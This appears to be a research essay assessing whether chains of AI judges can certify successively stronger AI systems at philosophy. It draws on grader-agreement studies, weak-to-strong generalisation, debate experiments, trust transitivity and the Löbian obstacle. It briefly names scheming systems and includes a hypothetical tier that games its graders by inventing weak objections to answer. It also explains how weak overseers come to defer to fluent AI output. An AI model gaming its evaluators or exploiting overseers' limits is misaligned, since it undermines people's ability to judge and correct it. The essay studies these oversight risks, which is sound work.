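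Dai would pause AI development to gain time. One critic replied that a pause would be much more useful, plausibly ten times as useful, once AI systems are capable enough to help with the problem. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, and argued that an early one would set a precedent and build the means to enforce a later one. If the early pause lasted until people could build aligned systems that were competent at philosophy and strategy, later pauses would be much easier to arrange.

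Another participant in these debates worried that people could use an unlimited goal, such as finding a perfect foundation for every belief, to justify pauses with serious downsides without ever showing progress. That seems a fair reason to start with narrower questions. For instance, people using either the ladder or Shulman's plan would need to know how far to trust intuitions about particular cases when they conflict with a simple principle. Philosophers could make progress on that without a complete theory of philosophy, and even a partial answer would give graders a better guide than their own taste.

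## Can a judge recognise philosophy better than its own?

Tier-by-tier certification needs judges who can recognise philosophy they couldn't have written. Bentham's Bulldog finds this plausible because many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being great philosophers themselves. A reader of Forethought's newsletter quoted the premise and replied, "This is not at all obvious to me."

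### Checking and producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To find the prime factors of 8,633 by trial, you might have to divide it by two dozen primes. To check that they are 89 and 97, you do one multiplication. Mathematical proofs are similar. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a checker doesn't need to know how anyone thought of the proof, and a machine can check it.

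AI researchers call a related difference the generator-discriminator gap, and they use it when they have one model criticise what another produces. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) think the gap probably explains why this arrangement has worked well in many fields, and they try the arrangement on philosophy.

Some philosophical work is easier to judge than to produce. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. It took some talent to think of the case, but almost anyone who hears it can see the problem with Cephalus's definition.

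But a counterexample only shows that a view is wrong. Suppose an AI system writes a book arguing that an insect's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's. Every paragraph might be fine and the conclusion still wrong, because the book omits a relevant consideration. The reader can discover this only by looking for that consideration, as the author should have done, and a reader less able than the author will be worse at this.

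Checking can also take too long. In Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI, Greenblatt and Stastny describe the work of making later systems trustworthy as open-ended and conceptual, and say that people can't check it effectively. Suppose a system thinks 30 times faster than a person and works for a year, so that the same thinking would take a person 30 years. If checking takes 1% of that time, a reviewer needs less than four months. If it takes half that time, the reviewer needs 15 years. Several reviewers could divide the work, but then none of them would have read all of it.

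Even short philosophical texts take a while to judge. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short criticism of a short text. Their meetings about the 52 criticisms in their agreement test added about nine minutes per criticism. Writing a one-paragraph objection might not take much longer than judging one.

### What a novice can go by

Philosophers have long studied this problem. In the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice with no usable opinion on a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other.

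Goldman distinguishes a novice judging experts from one expert judging another. Scientists can use their own views about the field to help judge a colleague. The philosophers who grade the first tier start in this position, although under the ladder they are not supposed to reward agreement with their conclusions. As the systems improve, their judges become more like novices.

A novice can judge two experts partly by their arguments. Many of the statements in them will be *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater can give those without knowing much.

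Philosophical arguments contain fewer specialist facts than medical ones, which should help the judge. But a language model can always produce another reply, so a philosopher learns very little from seeing it answer all 20 of her objections unless she can tell which answers are good. If she can, she is relying on her own assessment of the answers and not on the pattern of the debate.

The novice could instead ask how many other experts agree. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses a claim that you thought had a 50% chance of being true. You should now give it 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, you should go to about 94%. Goldman shows that this increase disappears if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false. His formula for the combined evidence is

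P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H),

where H is the claim and X and Y are the first and second experts' endorsements of it. For a blind follower, the second fraction is 1. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle isn't true in general. Still, judges who trained on the same books are a case where some caution about numbers seems right.

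Credentials are a third sign. Goldman assumes that authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental, so a certificate shows some agreement with the certifiers. That agreement is reassuring in chemistry, where the certifiers have made chemicals that work, but in philosophy it could mean that a system has learned its examiners' habits.

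Human authorship is also evidence of philosophical competence. A Daily Nous piece against AI-written philosophy contrasts a colleague who chose the words of an article with one who only approved a model's words. If this is right, a philosopher's signature on an AI-written paper is weaker evidence of competence than a signature used to be, because approving an argument takes less philosophical skill than producing one.

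A novice can also look for a motive for bias. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company that certifies the philosophical skill of a product it sells has a similar interest in the result. An outsider can discover this interest fairly easily, but would have more trouble noticing a bias that a whole profession shares.

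Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise may be a record of past success. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't, and we can tell that they do without becoming astronomers.

Philosophical questions rarely have a day when the answer becomes known. People sometimes agree that a theory was mistaken, as with logical positivism, but they decide this by doing more philosophy. Shulman's plan is partly a way around this difficulty, since it takes the track record from other fields. Tier-by-tier certification has to rely mostly on the other signs of competence, and a fluent AI system can produce several of them without being a good philosopher.

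Goldman thinks novices can sometimes choose reasonably between experts, mainly because they can check a few experts' records and then use those experts to assess others. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that experts' training gives them such a large advantage that novices have little hope of settling a question for themselves, but it also recommends giving up Goldman's problem.

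### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

In ethics, this is known as the credentials problem. A moral expert doesn't need another expert's advice, while a non-expert can't tell whether the advice is correct and so can't tell who the experts are. If non-experts have no other way to identify experts, the people who most need a certified moral philosopher can't certify one.

The problem gets worse if part of moral expertise is knowing the correct or best moral theory, as *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues. Graders would then have to know which theory that is before they could certify a system. On the ladder, graders avoid this by assessing how well a system reasons, but a system could get full marks without being an expert in this sense.

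The moral philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised a different difficulty. According to Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, she argues that people with controversial moral views aren't in a position to consider their own moral judgement more credible than that of the people who disagree with them. If she is right, tier-by-tier certification needs a reason for choosing one panel of philosophers over another as the first judges.

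If there are objective moral truths, it seems odd that people happily defer to experts on many subjects but find it suspicious to defer to one on morality. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath says this puzzle is formidable, though she prefers one solution. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion as a special case of our suspicion of deferring to anyone no better placed to judge than we are. On that explanation, people could reasonably defer to a system that was clearly better placed, but they would first have to establish that it was.

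*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. But they disagree about what it is, which would make it harder for them to write an exam for it.

Expertise comes in degrees, however, so the credentials problem is only serious for a judge who is far below the work she is judging. A decent philosopher reading a slightly better one can follow most of the arguments, find some real mistakes, and notice when an objection she thought was strong gets a good answer. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how good actual judges are.

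### Philosophers as judges

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. They expected experts who had settled views or took time to reflect to do better. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

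Participants read two versions of the trolley problem. Everyone got Switch, in which you divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. Half also got Push, in which you save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. The other half got Drop, in which you pull a lever that drops the hiker through a trapdoor instead. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

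Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone seem to have carried some of that disapproval over to Switch. The share of participants who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second.

The philosophers were no more resistant to this than the others. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, the difference could be due to chance.

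The researchers also asked half the participants to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order mattered just as much.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 on average. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when they read how many would "die". Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

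Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* says that later work has confirmed the findings about order. But one finding from 2012 didn't hold up in the second experiment. The order of the cases had also changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The second time, 59% endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite an older study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

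The experiments suggest that philosophers' grades will be unreliable wherever an argument depends on a reaction to a case. They don't show that philosophers are bad at grading arguments, which is most of the job the ladder gives them. Organisers could deal with the order effect by giving different graders the essays in different orders. The wording effect is harder to deal with, because every essay has some wording, and a system trained on the grades can learn which wordings score well.

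Another experiment tested whether people could recognise a particular philosopher's work. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four of the model's, which the researchers had not picked for quality, and had to identify Dennett's.

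*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports that readers of philosophy blogs identified Dennett's answer 48% of the time. Experts on his work did only slightly better, at 51%, and ordinary participants did not do statistically significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51.

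Recognising an author is different from recognising quality, since some of the model's answers may have been good, or a few of Dennett's dull. But if experts often can't distinguish a philosopher they know well from an imitation by a model that is now very old, they can't judge much about the thinking behind an answer from how convincing it sounds. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people guessed whether a human or an AI system had written a justification for a choice. They did better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time.

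### Do graders agree with each other?

Drucker and Mahowald's experiment is closer to what graders on the ladder would do. One copy of a model gets a definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", and looks for a counterexample. Another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. Drucker (a philosopher), Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students judged whether 60 of the counterexamples worked.

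All five accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having any fun. They disagreed about a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three thought this showed a flaw in a definition of accusing someone, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

On average, the raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples. Two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree about 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68²), so raw agreement is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a pair who agreed on 68% of the items, kappa is roughly (0.68 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 0.27. Across the ten pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38.

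That is low for an exam that would decide who judges the next generation. Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed much more closely, but only after their long meetings. There are probably facts about which objections are good, and people can detect them, but a grader working alone isn't very reliable.

### AI systems as judges

The main AI judge in the counterexample experiment was Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. It accepted only 36% of 1,200 counterexamples written by other copies of itself. This gives some support to the ladder's first premise, because the model identified much of its own work as bad.

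But Opus wasn't strict enough. On the 60 counterexamples that people also judged, it accepted 60%, almost twice as many as the average person. Opus disagreed with 108 of the 300 individual human judgements, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

Drucker and Mahowald's figures imply that the average human rater rejected more than half of what Opus accepted, and accepted only about a tenth of what it rejected. If the raters were mostly right, Opus's rejections were fairly trustworthy, but its acceptances, the kind of judgement that tier-by-tier certification depends on, were unreliable.

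Their explanations differed too. The people often gave short, intuitive verdicts ("classic!") and admitted they were unsure. Opus quoted the definition clause by clause and sometimes appealed to authority. One counterexample relied on children's make-believe being a game without rules. Four of the five people rejected it, but Opus accepted it, partly because psychologists and game theorists supposedly call make-believe a game.

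The definitions themselves didn't get much better. In a version with models from three companies, they grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round.

Cooper and colleagues also compared AI judges with human ones. They treated Emery Cooper's first ratings as the standard and used an error score to measure how far the other ratings were from it. The score, where lower is better, depends mainly on ratings of a criticism's overall quality and less on features such as clarity.

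| Human rater | Criticisms rated | Human's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model tested, gave scores that were about 28% to 50% further from Cooper's than a second person's were. The researchers concluded that top models were beginning to get close to experts. Models have improved a lot since 2025. But the human raters had discussed philosophy with one another, so some of their agreement may come from shared taste. The models did worse on squared error, where only a few of the leading ones beat a judge that gives every criticism the average score of just over 0.3. The researchers think this is partly because of how the models used the scale.

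The researchers also noticed that models sometimes make a correct point by accident, then show in the next sentence that they haven't understood it. A judge who already knows the point is tempted to give credit for it, while one who doesn't may be misled by the sentence that follows.

Legal philosophy may be easier to test. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the fact that judges with different views about the nature of law can reach different decisions from the same statutes and precedents. One task tests whether a model understands these views, and another tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. A grader can assess both without deciding which view is right. Tier-by-tier certification would eventually need graders who can help decide that too.

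None of these experiments tests the first premise directly. They show how well people and models judge work that is mostly at or below the level of a good human philosopher. A direct test would need a judge weaker than the author and some way to know who was right.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers have set up that situation in fields with known answers. In 2023, OpenAI introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. When GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it outperformed its teacher. With the best method, it typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

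Researchers measure success by how much the student recovers of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the same strong model would get after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 90%, and the student scores 80%, it has recovered (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap.

This helps answer the complaint that a judge must pass its mistakes on to the system it trains. A strong model may already understand the task and need only a rough indication of what people want. But it can also learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, especially if they follow a pattern, so the panel that always underrates fish would be a bad teacher. In philosophy, nobody can calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, because nobody has the correct answers needed to get the 90% figure.

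Later researchers looked for ways to help the weak side more. Lang, Huang and Li reported in 2025 that debate improves weak-to-strong generalisation. Kenton and colleagues had already used weak language models to judge debates on a wide range of tasks. These experiments also depended on questions with known answers.

### Help that misleads the judge

If two AI systems argue opposite sides, they can help a weak judge find the flaws in each other's arguments. Debate has done fairly well in some experiments. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. But when the judge heard only one adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, a stronger adviser made the judge less accurate, because the judge agreed with it more often.

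Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a probably more realistic situation, in which the judge knows the AI system's answer and knows that the system is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half the people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and half went straight to the conversation.

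Reading both sides improved judges' accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. To see how this could happen, suppose the model is right on 75% of questions, and judges are 95% accurate on those and 20% accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 20% = 76.25%. If the arguments lower the 95% to 90% and raise the 20% to 35%, the total is still 76.25%, because the judges catch more of the model's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

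A judge who agreed with the model every time would score 75% and contribute nothing. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge, and it becomes a worse measure as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 99% without catching any of the errors the judge is there to find.

In their second experiment, people read long answers from the model and then researched the subject online. Some also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, people became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. A philosopher who reads the literature on an AI system's argument could likewise become more confident in a flawed argument, especially if many of the papers make the same mistake.

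Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model had beaten both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to get the answer right. The teams may have won largely because people used their own knowledge where the model lacked it and otherwise agreed with the model. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge.

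A review of 106 experiments found that teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The teams lost most on decisions and did better at creating content. When the AI system was better than the people, adding people usually lowered its performance. Judging philosophy is closer to making a decision than to creating content, so human judges may be least useful in tier-by-tier certification once the AI systems have surpassed them.

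The best aid in Cooper and colleagues' work was simply rechecking one's own ratings. Cooper went back over nearly all of her ratings for the 52 criticisms, and her average distance from the group's final view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the best AI judges while doing this, but her impression was that they added little.

Her group's rating scheme also gives criticisms low marks for clarity when raters can't make sense of them, partly to stop systems from winning with arguments too tangled to refute. This is sensible when the author isn't much better than the judge. But if the author is far better, an argument may be hard to follow because it is deep, and the rule would then mark down the work that the ladder is supposed to find.

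### A small gap and a large one

The first premise is plausible for a system only slightly better than its judges. People agree on which objections work more often than chance would predict, and much more often after discussion. Both people and models can reject bad work of the kind they produce themselves. Panels could offset some of the judges' random errors. If each judge picks the better of two essays 60% of the time, a majority of five will pick it 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%, provided their mistakes are independent.

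The judges would need plenty of time, though. They should also compare essays with each other, because the AI judge in the counterexample experiment erred mainly in where it set the pass mark, and a judge that is too generous to everyone can still put two essays in the right order. Even with these precautions, there is more evidence that judges can identify bad philosophy than that they can tell very good philosophy from excellent philosophy.

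There is hardly any evidence that a judge can recognise philosophy far better than its own. No experiment here tested this, and the results from other fields are discouraging, since weaker judges tended to agree with whichever strong system they were hearing. Larger panels wouldn't fix this, because 25 judges would miss a mistake that no one at their level can see, just as five would.

The ladder's small steps, like Redwood Research's advice to hand over early, are meant to keep the gap in ability between a judge and the system it judges small. But developers don't control the size of a step very precisely. A new training method could produce a system far better at philosophy than its predecessor, and judges who can't assess the full extent of its ability might mistake a large gap for a small one.

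## Does approval pass from one tier to the next?

Suppose human philosophers correctly judge that tier one is good at philosophy, and tier one correctly judges that tier two is too. Then tier two is good at philosophy, but people may still lack reason to believe it. They have seen only that tier one approved tier two, and they also need evidence that tier one approves only good philosophers.

The ladder depends on the assumption that people have this evidence because they approved tier one. This treats approval as transitive, like "taller than". If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, Ann is taller than Cat. But many relations aren't transitive. Ann and Cat can both be friends with Ben without ever having met.

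### Doing philosophy, grading it and choosing graders

A certificate of philosophical competence could mean that a system does philosophy well, grades it well, or can tell who grades it well. A journal needs authors who can do philosophy, referees who can grade it, and an editor who knows which referees to ask.

An AI system can be good at writing counterexamples without being a good judge. Claude Opus 4.5 judged too leniently in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, and nobody could have learned this by reading the counterexamples it wrote.

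A hypothetical series of tiers shows how much damage this can do. Philosophers read 100 essays by tier one, find almost all of them good, and pass it without ever asking it to grade anything. Tier one grades essays by counting how many objections they answer. This is a poor rule, but it works on the candidates for tier two, which learned to write from human philosophers. Their essays that answer more objections are also better, so tier one picks an excellent candidate.

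Tier two learned to grade from tier one's marks, so it also grades by counting objections. Developers have trained the candidates for tier three on marks like these, and one candidate has learned to invent thirty weak objections and answer them all. Tier two gives it the highest marks and passes it.

| Judge | Philosophy it writes | How it grades | Verdict on the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Good | By the quality of the reasoning | Pass, correctly |
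| Tier one | Good | By counting answered objections | Pass, correctly |
| Tier two | Good | By counting answered objections | Pass, wrongly |
| Tier three | Bad | Unknown | None yet |

Anyone who checked tiers one and two by reading their essays would find nothing wrong. In this small example, people could still catch the mistake by reading tier three's essays. If the same mistake happened at tier twelve, they might not be able to tell a weak objection from one too deep for them.

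The philosophers could test how well tier one grades before they approve it. They would need essays on which counting objections gives the wrong answer, since that rule does well on ordinary essays. If they find a tier one that grades well, it will pick a tier two that is good at philosophy. But if nobody has tested whether tier one can recognise good *graders*, tier two may still grade by counting objections, and the same failure would occur one tier later.

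Universities seem to manage with a similar arrangement. A doctorate mainly tests research, and new doctors go on to examine others although hardly anyone has checked whether they can. But students are usually about as able as their examiners, and many outsiders can understand the thesis. In tiered certification, each new tier of AI is supposed to be more able than its examiners, and fewer outsiders can follow the work.

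### Trusting a recommendation

Researchers in computer security have studied chains of approval since at least the 1990s, because a computer often has to decide whether to accept a message from a stranger when a third party vouches for it. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue that designers shouldn't accept arrangements in which B can add to what A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. People who trust whatever tier one approves have accepted such an arrangement.

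A chain of approval can fail even when everyone in it is honest and well informed. In Christianson's *Living in an Impossible World* (2013), Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. But Carol does this because she fancies Bob, so Alice gets a worse deal. A candidate AI could likewise serve its judge well for reasons that don't extend to people. For example, tier one might find tier two's advice excellent because tier one can see which steps are guesses, but a person reading the same advice might mistake the guesses for conclusions.

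Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates trusting someone to do a thing (functional trust) from trusting their recommendation of others (referral trust). Suppose Alice asks Bob for a mechanic, Bob asks Claire, and Claire recommends Eric. Alice needs referral trust in Bob, Bob needs the same in Claire, and Claire needs functional trust in Eric. Neither Bob nor Claire needs to be able to fix a car. Jøsang's rule is that the last link must be functional trust and every earlier link referral trust.

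Suppose people want answers from tier three. They need referral trust in tier one, tier one needs referral trust in tier two, and only tier two needs functional trust in tier three. But when people grade tier one's essays, they collect evidence for functional trust, which is what they would need if they wanted tier one to answer the questions itself. Using that evidence for the whole chain is like letting Eric choose your next mechanic because he did a good job on the brakes. He may well choose better than you would, so the evidence has some value, but nobody has measured how much.

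Each link in a chain of trust also has to cover the same subject. If Alice trusts Bob with her child and Bob trusts Eric with his car, that gives no one a reason to leave the child with Eric. Jøsang therefore requires every earlier link to cover whatever the last person is trusted to do. If people certified tier one's judgement only on decision theory, the chain doesn't support tier three's verdict on digital minds. This is awkward because the higher tiers are supposed to answer questions that no human has thought of yet.

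Trust also differs from reliance. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* gives the example of a passenger who relies on a pilot, who relies on the ground crew. The passenger therefore relies on the ground crew too, whether she knows it or not. Anyone who acts on tier ten's advice relies in the same way on the nine tiers below it, but may have good reason to trust only the first.

Relying on someone else's judgment is less dangerous when you can check it. Christianson describes a man who certifies software but leaves the testing to a colleague. His customer doesn't need to trust either of them if the tests are public and she can run them herself. Similarly, people could regrade some of tier two's essays to find out how well tier one had graded them.

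*Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) describes a similar problem in online shopping. To decide which merchants to trust, a shopper must decide which recommenders to trust, and to do that she must try some of the merchants they recommend. Shoppers can escape this circle because they can tell whether the parcel arrived. In tier-by-tier certification, people can escape it only while they can still judge the recommended systems themselves.

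### What an induction over tiers must carry forward

Say that a system is at level 0 if it does philosophy well, at level 1 if it can also recognise systems at level 0, at level 2 if it can also recognise systems at level 1, and so on. If people correctly certify tier one at level 5, it can pick a tier two at level 4, which can pick a tier three at level 3, and so on down to tier six at level 0. Tier six does philosophy well, but nobody has any assurance about its choice of tier seven.

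A ladder with *n* tiers therefore needs a first tier at level *n* − 1, and a ladder with no fixed top needs a property that doesn't weaken from one tier to the next. The natural candidate is defined in terms of itself. A *good judge* does philosophy well and can recognise good judges among systems somewhat more capable than itself. The induction then requires that people correctly certify tier one as a good judge, and that any good judge pass only successors that are also good judges. Clymer's induction has the same form, with safety in place of judgement.

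The property also has to include the will to use the skill, which a scheming system would lack.

This property is harder to test than to define. People could give tier one the marks and comments of twenty graders, some reliable and some secretly following a rule such as counting objections, and check whether it ranks the graders correctly. They would know the correct ranking because they had built the bad graders. But all twenty would be at or below human level, while the definition is about judges above it, so people would have to extrapolate even at the first step.

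A more hopeful possibility is that every level requires the same skill. To judge a grader, you read its comments and ask whether they give good reasons for its marks. Those comments are short philosophical arguments, so someone who can grade philosophy can probably also grade the graders, and the graders of those graders, without learning anything new. If so, people need to test only for good grading.

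This seems plausible for human philosophers, but less so for AI systems, because their comments don't always show how they chose a mark. The system that counts objections might write a thoughtful comment under every essay, and a reader would assume the comment explained the mark.

### The Löbian obstacle

Mathematical logic has a similar problem. In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied *tiling agents*, agents that build successors that work the same way, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The two researchers ran into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

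Imagine a cautious agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It proves things in a fixed system of axioms and rules, T. It wants to build a faster successor that is just as cautious and also uses T. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to approve the successor's rule for acting:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
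2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. The agent can prove things only in T, so T would have to prove that T's own proofs about safety are reliable.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out in every case that matters. For any statement X, a system like T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T already proves X.

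The agent can therefore vouch only for actions that T already proves safe, and it would have to find all of those proofs in advance. A system that vouched for all its own proofs would be inconsistent. It would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem, with "0 = 1" as X, it would then also prove that 0 = 1.

The agent can still accept any particular proof that the successor shows it, but it can't approve proofs it hasn't seen. People who certify tier one are in a similar position, because they vouch for arguments they haven't read.

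One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. If logicians add an axiom to T which states that T's proofs are reliable, they get a stronger system, and an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses T. They can repeat this as often as they like, but each successor has one fewer addition than its predecessor, so an agent that starts with five can have only five generations of successors. The levels in the previous section run down in the same way. This solution also makes each successor's system weaker, although each tier of the ladder is supposed to reason better than its judge.

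Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. In 2016, researchers at MIRI described *logical induction*, which uses probability in place of proof. It gives probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has settled them, and it comes to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, if the only information it has about a claim is that it will later give the claim at least 90%, it gives the claim about 90% or more now. However, this holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

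Löb's theorem doesn't show that a tier can never have good reason to approve its successor, because judges on the ladder need good evidence, not proof. Mathematicians can't prove within ordinary arithmetic that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and few of them are troubled by this. A complete solution to the obstacle the theorem poses wouldn't address the main worry about the ladder, which is that its judges have flaws nobody has noticed. The obstacle would arise even for an agent whose reasoning was flawless.

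Still, an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that all its own proofs are reliable. Likewise, a reasoner's endorsement of its own methods is no evidence that they are sound. If tier four passes tier five partly because tier five reasons exactly the way tier four does, that part of the verdict gives people no new reason to trust either tier.

### Do AI judges rank consistently?

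Transitivity can also fail within a single judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers tier two's essays to tier one's, and tier three's to tier two's, but prefers tier one's to tier three's. Each new tier has beaten the one before it, but the judge's preferences form a cycle.

Even sensible standards can produce circular preferences. Suppose three essays rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for rigour, B, C, A for originality, and C, A, B for clarity. A judge who compares two essays at a time and prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

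A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would go in a circle on a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. AI judges mostly do better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the answers that three other models gave to the same instructions, showing them each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, not much better than a coin toss. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

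A model's judgments can be mostly consistent on average and still contradict each other on many documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged the summaries' coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, meaning that a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple. On the worst document, 30% of one model's triples were circular.

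Xu and colleagues found no circles once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole set of instructions. If developers compared tiers on hundreds of questions, an overall circle would probably be rare, though the judge could still be unreliable on any one question.

Many apparent contradictions also come from ties. A judge may call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 15.2% of small sets of answers when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Most contradictions in their tests involved ties, and they cut the rate to 4.4% by using the probabilities behind the model's verdicts. Such ties needn't be mistakes, because you may be unable to tell neighbouring shades of grey apart and still see the difference between the first and the third.

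Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, go further and argue that inconsistency is weak evidence that a judge is bad. Six fairly small models ranked 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. In between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, a model tied A with B and B with C, but not A with C. None of the models produced strict circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the school texts, one model changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the texts, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of a model that changed its verdict on 22%. Most of the changes were on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake matters little.

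That is reassuring for someone who wants a rough ranking of 200 essays, but less so for tier-by-tier certification, where neighbouring tiers are supposed to be close in ability. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, changed its verdict on 7% of pairs after the order of the two answers was swapped. When all six answers came from the same model, Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%.

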